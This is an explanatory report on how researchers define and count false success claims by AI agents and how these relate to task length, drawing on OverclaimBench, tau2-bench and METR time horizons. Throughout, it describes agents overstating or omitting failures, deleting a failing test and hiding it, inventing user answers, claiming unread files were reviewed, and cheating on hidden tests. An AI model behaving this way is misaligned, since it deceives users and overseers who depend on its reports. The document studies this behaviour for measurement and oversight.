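# False success claims by AI agents: how to measure them as tasks get longer

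## What is a false success claim, and how is one counted?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools such as a shell or a file editor, reads the results, and continues until it decides to stop. It then reports to the user what it did. A false success claim is a statement in that report that the agent finished something, checked it or got it working, when the record of the run or the state it left behind shows otherwise.

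*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research group Transluce, gives an example from a real coding session. An agent had to update a project's integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. It could not convert one failing test, in a file called `resume_test.go`, so it deleted the test. In its logged reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was still intact. It then wrote the developer a summary full of check marks, including one beside "Integration Tests Converted". Under that heading it reported 16 converted tests in the same file, and the passage that Transluce reproduces does not mention the deleted one.

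The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, such as Claude Code or Codex. The transcript is the record of the run, with every message, tool call and tool result. The final report is the message or document in which the agent tells the user how the run went. To check a report, researchers use either an end-state check or an LLM judge. An end-state check is a program that inspects the files, database or system after the run to determine whether the agent did the task. An LLM judge is another language model that reads the report or the transcript and labels it by a written rubric.

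The final report matters because it is often all that anyone reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers now hand off a task and come back to a report, and that an agent resuming the job in a later session may depend on the same report.

The jobs have also grown longer. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and put it at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) follows the estimates made by METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.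 The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

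METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the agent runs for 12 hours. A horizon measured on a benchmark also does not transfer directly to messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% success horizon for real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an upward adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. So agents that can do very long tasks still fail at many short ones, and most of those failures end with the agent writing a report.

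### The kinds of false claim

In the crudest kind of false success claim, an agent says it did work that it never did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that say they have read a file they never opened. A false claim can also appear in a mostly true list. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent included a chart button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. It had written the tooltip component and imported it into the right file, but had never attached it to the button.

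An agent can also report results it never received. In one worked example from Zhang's rubric, an agent in a planning workflow had to interview the user and save the answers, which later agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken and returned an empty acknowledgement sixteen times. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then committed the file and presented a list of "decisions" to the user, who asked where the answers had come from.

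An agent's report can leave out a failure without containing a false sentence, so it is useful to distinguish omissions from explicit false claims. Smyth and colleagues sort reports of incomplete file reviews into admissions, which disclose the gap; omissions, which don't mention it; and explicit overclaims, which assert full coverage. They group omissions and overclaims as "misleading". That seems fair in their setting, since the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The case for counting an omission as a false claim is weaker when nobody asked for that information.

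The hardest kind of false success claim to judge is one the agent states with certainty though nothing in the record supports it. In an example from Yang and colleagues' collection, an agent ran Biome, a code checker, and filtered its output down to a line with the number of files checked and a note that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent announced "All clean". The line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors, and later validation found a formatting error. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it.

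How common is each? Yang and colleagues coded 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category:

- 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.
- 45 (13.3%) misreported a measurement, an action or the outcome of a check.
- 42 (12.4%) gave a faulty technical explanation, such as a guess about the cause of a bug presented as a finding.
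- 28 (8.3%) credited real work or information to the wrong source, object or version.

Invented work is a small part of this. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In a much more typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update never received the work. These proportions cover only claims that a user noticed, though, and users are much more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a file that the agent never read.

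### What falls outside the term

An agent that fails and says so has made no false claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this honest failure, as when a customer-service agent tells the caller that it can't apply an override or hands the caller over to a human. An agent can also do the work correctly but describe it inaccurately. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data created four to-do files exactly as it should have, then reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14 when it had gone from 6 to 10.

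Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, put the distinction into symbols. Take the user's instruction *x*, the transcript τ and the final report *R*. Let φ_exec(*x*, τ) equal 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed *x* as required, and 0 if it doesn't. Let φ_report(*x*, *R*) equal 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful when

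φ_exec(*x*, τ) < φ_report(*x*, *R*),

which with two binary values can only mean 0 on the left and 1 on the right. An agent that could not open the required file and used a web search instead is still faithful on this definition, provided that it clearly discloses the switch. The formula has one bit for the whole job, so the miscounted to-do list slips through it: the agent finished, and reported that it had finished.

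A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a false statement about the world or the input. Smyth and colleagues distinguish false success claims from hallucinations by what a checker compares the statement with. A false success claim is checked against the agent's own tool records, which are already in its context. An agent that reports passing tests after a failed run had the record of that failure, whereas a model that gets a historical date wrong may never have been given the right one. Advani separates the two less firmly and is willing to call false success a form of hallucination about task completion.

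Cheating on a test is easy to confuse with misreporting because the two often occur together. Zhang has separate rubrics for the two acts in Transluce's deleted-test case, the deletion and the summary. Deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code counts as "monitor evasion", meaning that the agent weakened a check on its own work, and it counts even if the agent tells the user. Telling the user would have avoided only the misreporting, which Zhang calls "overselling". An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking the rules. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on this "corrupt success" and notes that it cannot overlap with false success as he counts it, because corrupt success passes an end-state check.

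Lying requires knowing that a claim is false, and most of the researchers here leave knowledge out of their definitions. Smyth and colleagues' definition requires no inference about intent. Xu and colleagues chose "unfaithfulness" to avoid "deception", the word Guo and colleagues had used for much the same behaviour. Under Zhang's rubric, a case counts if a reasonable user would come away with a wrong picture when the accurate one was available to the agent. What the agent knew matters only in deciding whether the case is severe. In the case of the deleted test, the agent's reasoning mentions the deletion just before the summary, which is about as strong as evidence of knowledge gets. Even that doesn't establish that the agent meant to mislead anyone, since people also leave inconvenient details out of summaries through carelessness.

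### Four ways to define a case

Researchers commonly use one of four rules to mark runs with false reports, and the runs they mark depend on the rule.

**The end state contradicts the report.** Advani used public runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program compares the system's final state with the state the task required. He sorted the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs using word patterns, with phrases such as "successfully" or "unable", and counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 that he could not classify. Human labels matched this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

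The program's decision about whether the task failed doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. But the method only works for tasks with a checkable end state, which a lot of real work lacks. It also can't detect false statements about a task that succeeded, such as a false claim to have read a file, because reading a file doesn't change the end state. The rule can also count true statements as false. If an agent cancels a reservation but gets another required detail wrong, the program records a failure. A closing message containing "successfully cancelled" is then counted as a false success claim, even though the agent did cancel the reservation.

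**Some benchmarks count a claim as false when the transcript contradicts it.** OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built from file-review tasks, counts a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file entered the agent's context. A claim of full review is false if the agent left a file untouched and did not qualify the claim to cover the gap. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, has a similarly strict rule. Failing a hidden test later does not count against a report about the testing done during development. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of a final program that differed from every version it had run.

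This standard is fair to the agent, because the evidence against its claim was in its own context. It also covers claims about how the work was done, which end-state checks miss. But it requires the whole transcript. Several harnesses let an agent delegate to subagents, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' separate records before they could say what any agent had read. The standard also can't be used to judge a claim that the software works if the transcript contains no evidence either way.

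**The transcript fails to support the report.** Here the agent has the burden of proof. Yang and colleagues mark a claim as unfaithful if there is evidence against it or if it asserts more than the records establish. The claim that the plugin "should start normally" therefore counts even before the user tries it. A user deciding whether to ship something probably cares about this category as much as any other.

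Some of the claims flagged this way will be true, and Yang and colleagues say that a gap in support doesn't by itself make a claim false. Whoever counts the claims must also decide how much an agent may infer. In one run, an agent said that the command `npm install` had generated a lock file, which is what that command normally does. The file had been absent before and the installation had succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. Their automated detector flagged it because the agent never checked whether the file was there. Two studies that both report "unsupported claims" can also be counting different things. Yang and colleagues don't flag a claim just because no test was run, but under Zhang's rubric a missing test is enough if the agent said that something was verified or working.

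If an agent says "I ran the tests" and a complete transcript contains no test run, the transcript contradicts the claim. But if the agent says "the login page works" without ever having opened the page, the claim is only unsupported, because the page might work.

**The user objects.** Tang and colleagues identify a reporting problem when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back in the log. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and kept the 395 claims where the agent then admitted the problem. The user's objection adds evidence that was not in the transcript when the agent made its claim. In one case, an agent added calls to set up a database and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors, because every chunk of SQL began with a comment and the setup routine was discarding them all.

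Counting user objections misses false claims that nobody checked. This is a serious gap, because a user who is completely fooled by a false report won't object. Objections may also produce false positives, since an agent might concede a point just because the user is annoyed. Yang and colleagues therefore went back to the records, but the records could not settle 56 of the 395 claims.

Different checks catch the deleted test and the discarded SQL. Running the remaining tests could easily have missed the deletion, but it is obvious from the transcript. In the database case, the transcript contains a real edit and a plausible explanation, and a quick check of the running system is enough to show that the claim is false.

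### What to divide by

A count of false reports means little without a denominator, and Smyth and colleagues' data show how much the choice of denominator matters. The agent touched every file in 366 of their 1,140 runs. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 152 ended with an admission, 213 with an omission and 409 with an explicit claim of full coverage. The omissions and false claims add up to 622 misleading reports, which can be divided by all 1,140 runs or by only the 774 incomplete ones.

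| Divide by | Question it answers | OverclaimBench |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | How often does starting a run end in a misleading report? | 622 of 1,140 (54.6%) |
| Incomplete runs | When the agent fell short, how often did it hide that? | 622 of 774 (80.4%) |
| Completion reports | When the agent claims full coverage, how often is the claim false? | at least 409 of 775 (52.8%) |

The middle row is the misreporting rate given failure. The last row is the false share of completion reports. It assumes that all 366 complete runs ended in a claim of full coverage, because Smyth and colleagues did not sort those runs by what the agent claimed. That gives 409 + 366 = 775 such claims. If some complete runs ended without one, the total is smaller and the false share is higher.

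The three rates are tied together by simple algebra. Write *f* for the share of runs that fail, *m* for the misreporting rate given failure, and *c* for the share of successful runs whose report claims success. Then the rate over all runs is *f* × *m*, and the false share of completion reports is

*f m* / (*f m* + (1 − *f*) *c*),

as long as *m* counts only explicit claims. In Advani's tau2-bench runs *f* is 17.5% and *m* is 35.6%, so false successes are 6.2% of all runs. Setting *c* to 1 gives a false share of about 7%. A reader who sees "36% of failures" and one who sees "6% of runs" are looking at the same 616 conversations.

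The per-run rate is the share of runs that fail multiplied by the share of those failures that are misreported, so it can fall when agents fail less often, even if the way they describe their failures hasn't changed. It can also rank models incorrectly on candour. On OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 gave a misleading report in 62 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 56, which makes Sol look slightly better. But Sol finished 41 of its reviews and Grok only 18. Among the incomplete reviews, Sol's report was misleading in 56 of 59 (94.9%) and Grok's in 62 of 82 (75.6%).

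Dividing by failures isolates reporting better, but it still doesn't give a clean comparison between models. A stronger model fails on fewer tasks, and those tend to be harder, so two models' false-success rates are measured on different situations. The sample also shrinks as models improve. The denominator depends on which runs are excluded, too. Advani's second dataset, from a benchmark of personal-app tasks called AppWorld, gives a false-success rate of 75.8% among failures (1,425 of 1,879 runs). He left out two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, as well as runs that stopped without recording any status. Both exclusions are sensible, since a status that never varies carries no information, but they mean that the 75.8% describes only agents that sometimes admit failure.

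A report can also contain many claims. In a random sample of 435 real work reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162, or 37.2%. The accuracy figures for their detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 individual claims they could settle, or 20.5%, were unfaithful. The 2,356 claims came from 409 of the reports, an average of nearly six each. If unfaithful claims were scattered at random, about 70% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share is about half that, so unfaithful claims seem to cluster in the same reports, although some of the gap must come from reports varying in length. Longer reports have more chances to include an unfaithful claim, so flagging a report for a single one penalises agents for being thorough.

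Whole sessions have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhang's rubric has the judge score each session at its worst point, and a later correction does not erase an earlier false claim. Suppose an agent answers each user message with a report, and 1% of those reports are false. A session with two messages then has a 2% chance of being flagged, and a session with fifty has a 39% chance, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. Dividing by user turns (the number of messages the user sent) removes that effect. However, it treats all turns alike, even though one message may start ten seconds of work and the next three hours.

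## How does task length enter the measurement?

To test whether agents make more false success claims on longer tasks, researchers need a measure of task length. Here, task length means the time a skilled human needs for the task, unless the text says otherwise. Researchers could instead measure how long the agent runs, how many steps it takes, how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it uses, or how many items the task requires, such as files to read.

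### Measures of length

Users waiting for an agent notice how long it runs, but METR doesn't report running time because it varies greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's exact setup. A faster server shortens a run even if the agent does the same things.

Step and token counts don't depend on the server. They also probably better reflect how hard a run is to report on, since an agent with 2,000 tool results has more to keep track of than one with 20. But they do depend on how the run went. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* sorts a sample of failed runs by cause. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 failures, which makes a run longer, while o1 gave up too early in half of its 32, which makes a run shorter. A chart of misreporting against steps would therefore partly show how each model tends to fail.

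The number of required items is easy to set in advance, but METR doesn't accept it as a measure of length. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. That rule is reasonable for measuring ability, but the number of items still matters for reports, because an agent that has to review 200 files has 200 chances to skip one, however easy each file is.

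Researchers can fix a task's human time before any agent starts, so they can use it to compare models and harnesses. But that time depends on who does the task. On a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a job that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted.

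Many tasks have no good measurement of length. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but it had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Even the measured times are noisy. In a March research note, METR (2026) put 80% of individual human timings within a factor of about three of the true length and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four, so a task estimated at eight hours could be a two-hour task.

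Human time is also a rough proxy for difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers how hard each task is for models from which models solve it, and finds that this difficulty closely tracks the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship to curve and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty rises much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length. If the rate of misreporting looked flat across the first range, the reason could be that the tasks barely got harder. Human time is an even less reliable guide to difficulty across different kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

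### From human time to a success rate

METR runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, the predicted success rate is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

The probability of success is one half when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* when β is 1. In the original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

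An agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts at a given task length may solve some of those tasks every time and others never. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on half of its attempts at the mixed third, about two-thirds of its failures come from tasks it never solves, so a misreporting rate measured at that length mostly reflects how the agent reports on work it can't do.

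The fitted curve can also produce counterintuitive results. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force a shallower slope, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The data are also sparse in places. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the 1-to-4-hour range, where the best models of 2025 had their horizons.

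### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one parameter. It comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that the task contains. This chance is the hazard. If it is constant, the success rate for a task of length *L* is

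*p*(*L*) = 2^(−*L*/*h*),

and *h* is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close given the noise. On a set of mathematical programming problems, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds that exponential decay and METR's curve rank models similarly, and warns against inferring a mechanism from METR's fit.

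Within a year, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant hazard, accepting the results of Hamilton (2026). Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k*. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a *k* of about 0.37. Hamilton didn't find that the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's overall, as each was better for seven models. The two curves agree in the middle but diverge at the ends, and the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

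The claim that the hazard declines has its own problem, which Ord had raised in a footnote to the first paper. The hazard measured across a mix of tasks can fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours. The average success rate at 4 hours is 45%. With a single constant hazard it would drop to 20% at 8 hours, but the mixture gives 36%, because almost all the harder tasks have failed by 4 hours and the success rate on the easier ones falls slowly.

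Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that, in general, a curve of success against length can't rule out a constant hazard, or even a rising one. Running the same task repeatedly can help. At a length where the success rate is *p*, two runs of the same task would both succeed with probability *p*² if all tasks were equally hard, but with probability *p* if each task were either always or never solvable. The real data are much closer to the second case than chance would produce. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's count that all runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

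Zhao's reanalysis found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, it suggested a rising one. That result depends on many assumptions, including that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which can't be tested with METR's data. The result also disappears in the newer dataset if Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. So the constant hazard is a useful baseline for calculations, but nobody has shown that agents fail at a constant rate.

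### Combining failure with misreporting

The earlier algebra carries over once both of its rates can vary with length. With 1 − *p*(*L*) as the share of runs that fail and *q*(*L*) as the misreporting rate given failure, again counting only explicit claims,

false claims per run = (1 − *p*(*L*)) × *q*(*L*).

If the agent reports every success as a success, the false share of completion reports is

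(1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*).

The values in the table below are hypothetical. They assume a constant hazard and hold *q* at 20% for every task length, so the agent is equally candid about failures on short and long tasks. The first three columns of results are for a model with a 4-hour horizon, so *p* = 2^(−*L*/4), with *L* in hours.

| Task length | Success rate | False claims per run | False share of completion reports | False share with a 16-hour horizon |
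|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 84.1% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10% | 16.7% | 3.6% |
| 16 hours | 6.25% | 18.8% | 75% | 16.7% |

At 16 hours, three out of four reports of success are false because the agent rarely succeeds. It misreports no higher a proportion of its failures than it did at 15 minutes. For the false share of success reports at 16 hours to match the 3.6% at one hour, *q* would have to fall from 20% to about 0.25%.

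Raising the horizon from 4 to 16 hours, as in the last column, cuts the false share on one-hour tasks from 3.6% to 0.9% with no change in honesty. A developer who tested both agents on one-hour tasks and looked only at false completion reports would see a fourfold improvement in reporting, even though the second agent was only better at doing the tasks.

The figures above assume a constant hazard. With a Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 and the same 4-hour horizon, the false share is 2.7% at 15 minutes instead of 0.9%, and 44% at 16 hours instead of 75%. It still rises with task length, but far less steeply. Someone who predicted the false share on long tasks from short ones could be badly wrong just by choosing the wrong success curve.

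Benchmark errors matter most on short tasks, where real failures are rare. METR warns that measuring 99% horizons would require tasks with far less than 1% of the results mislabelled. Mislabelled results also distort counts of false claims. Suppose that 2% of 15-minute tasks have broken checks that reject correct work. The agent does nearly all of those tasks correctly and reports success, but each of these true reports is counted as a false claim. These spurious cases would outnumber the real false claims by more than two to one.

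The success rate also depends on what the evaluator accepts as success. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by submitting code that revealed a hidden test suite. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, though METR doesn't consider either figure robust. With *q* at 20%, the constant-hazard formula gives a false share at 16 hours of 25% for the first horizon and less than 1% for the second. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because a model that cheats its way to a passing score is likely to report success, so counting those runs as failures would also raise *q*.

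Holding *q* fixed is the least realistic part of the example. With a 4-hour half-life, the first fatal mistake in a failed 16-hour task comes, on average, after 4.7 hours' worth of human work. If the agent carries on, it does another 11.3 hours' worth before its final report, compared with about half an hour's worth in a failed one-hour task. An agent might well lose track of a failure over the longer stretch, but it also has more time to discover it, so we can't tell from the formula whether *q* rises with task length.

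### Many claims in one report

The more claims a report makes, the more likely it is to contain a false one, even when the job succeeds. The same is true of the number of reports in a session. If each claim independently has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim among *n* is 1 − 0.995^*n*, or 4.9% for 10 claims and 63% for 200.

Claims in a real report are not independent. An agent that misreads one test result may repeat the mistake in the summary, the list of completed features and the advice on what to do next. If the 200 claims came in 20 groups of 10, and each group were entirely true or entirely false, the chance of at least one false claim would be 9.5% instead of 63%. The clustering in Yang and colleagues' reports suggests that this happens in practice. Claims also differ in how likely they are to be false. "I edited this file" is much harder to get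 wrong than "this fixes the crash", and a long report may contain many claims like the first.

Clustering doesn't change the average number of false claims, which is one per 200-claim report in every version of the example. Researchers can therefore compare short and long reports by the number of false claims per 100 claims, without assuming independence. But a user may care more about the share of reports that contain any false claim, because a single one may ruin a release.

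### Three patterns across successive models

Now suppose *q* varies with task length, and a developer replaces a model that has a 4-hour horizon with one that has a 16-hour horizon. In the invented numbers below, the old model misreports a larger share of its failures on longer tasks. The other rows show three ways the new model could differ.

| Misreporting rate given failure | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
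|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| New model, *q* falls at every length | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| New model, *q* falls only on short tasks | 2.5% | 20% | 40% |
| New model, *q* depends on length relative to the horizon | 5% | 10% | 20% |

In the first pattern, the model has become more candid about failure wherever it fails, which is what a developer would hope for. The second could arise if training rewards accurate reports only on short tasks, where a grader can easily check them, and the habit of reporting accurately doesn't carry over to longer ones.

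In the third pattern, *q* depends on *L*/*h*, the task's length relative to the model's horizon. If a new model has four times the horizon of an old one, its *q* on a 16-hour task equals the old model's *q* on a 4-hour task, so misreporting moves to longer tasks rather than disappearing.

All three patterns look like progress on one-hour tasks. They differ at each model's own horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. The old model's horizon is 4 hours, and it misreports 20% of its failures on tasks of that length. The new model's horizon is 16 hours, and there it misreports 10% of its failures under the first pattern, 40% under the second and 20% under the third.

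The relevant comparison depends on whether users assign longer jobs to the new model. Under the third pattern, someone who keeps assigning 4-hour jobs sees the false share of completion reports fall from 16.7% to 1.9%. Someone who moves up to 16-hour jobs, because the new model can do half of them, still sees 16.7%. Under the second pattern, that person's false share rises to 29%, even though the new model is better at the work and no less likely to admit failure on jobs of any given length.

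The third pattern could also be reversed. When a job is far beyond an agent's ability, the failure may be obvious, as when the program won't start, and the agent may admit it. A failure on an easy job is more likely to be a slip the agent didn't notice. The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok-4.6 on OverclaimBench fits this, but models from different companies can differ for many other reasons. If failures become harder to notice as models improve, *q* at a given length could rise while the number of false claims per run falls.

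## How often do agents misreport in tests where the truth is known?

In a controlled test, researchers set the task and record everything the agent does, so they don't have to wait for a user to notice a false report. Researchers found almost no false reports in some of these tests, but in others, more than 90% of a model's failed runs ended with one. The tests used different models, but also different tasks, prompts and rules for calling a report false.

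### Long reviews that the agent could have finished

OverclaimBench (Smyth et al.) tests what agents report when they stop a long task early. The agent gets a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief. The tools work, no file is missing, and the prompt doesn't encourage exaggeration.

The smallest of the five tasks is a security audit of a billing service, with 100 source files and about 17,000 tokens of text. The largest is vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, at 381,000 tokens. In the other three, the agent reviews the configuration of a company's servers (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready to ship (221 files), or turns a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan for roughly the next two weeks. Every proprietary model can fit any of these folders in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Even the proofs fill only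 76% of the smallest window.

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times each on every task. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A program then counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one distinctive line from it, including in search results or through a subagent. Seeing the file's name was not enough. This rule is generous, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. In one run that counted as complete, GPT-5.6 Sol said that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines.

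An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the 774 incomplete runs by whether the agent's report admitted the gap, omitted it or explicitly claimed full coverage. The judge saw the report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, but not the transcript. Smyth and colleagues had it classify each run eight times, and it gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had omitted the gap or claimed full coverage, and both count as misleading. The headline figure therefore depends little on random variation in the judge's answers, though the judge could still be consistently wrong.

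The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Misleading share of incomplete runs | Explicit false claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75.5% | 73.6% |
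| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 75.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 82.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 82.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 90.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 96.2% | 56.4% |

The last two columns rank the models very differently. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned. It admitted the gap in 25 runs and denied it in 36. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 runs but rarely made an explicit false claim, so counting only explicit claims would rank it the most honest of the twelve models by a wide margin.

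Some of the explicit claims are blatantly false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". The omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully told the user that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but left out that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Agents can also report accurately how much they read. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of them line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

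Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to report that their reviews were incomplete.

### What the false reports hid

An unread file may not matter if it contains nothing important. Smyth and colleagues therefore planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the test, they listed every line a reader would need to see to identify each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and stopped reporting it once they had repaired it.

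Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The paper's figure of "1.8 times" is the ratio of these two rates. Agents that didn't mention the gap in their coverage missed 42.0%, and agents that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%.

Honest reports came with the worst reviews, probably because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. The 1.8 figure has the same problem. The number of files an agent touched also depended strongly on the task, so pooling the tasks mixes the effect of skipping files with the difficulty of the defects. A cleaner comparison is that agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents miss defects because they skip files, and users find out about the skipped files only if the report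 discloses them.

Reading a file didn't guarantee a sound review, either. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the defective proof and asked for a sign-off, some runs approved it. Their reports restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file that had none. OverclaimBench would not count these as false claims, because the agent had opened the file.

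### Requiring subagents

Splitting the work among subagents might help if agents skip files because reading them all is tedious. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models. They ran each task 20 times per model with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction not to, for a total of 1,200 additional runs.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
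| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
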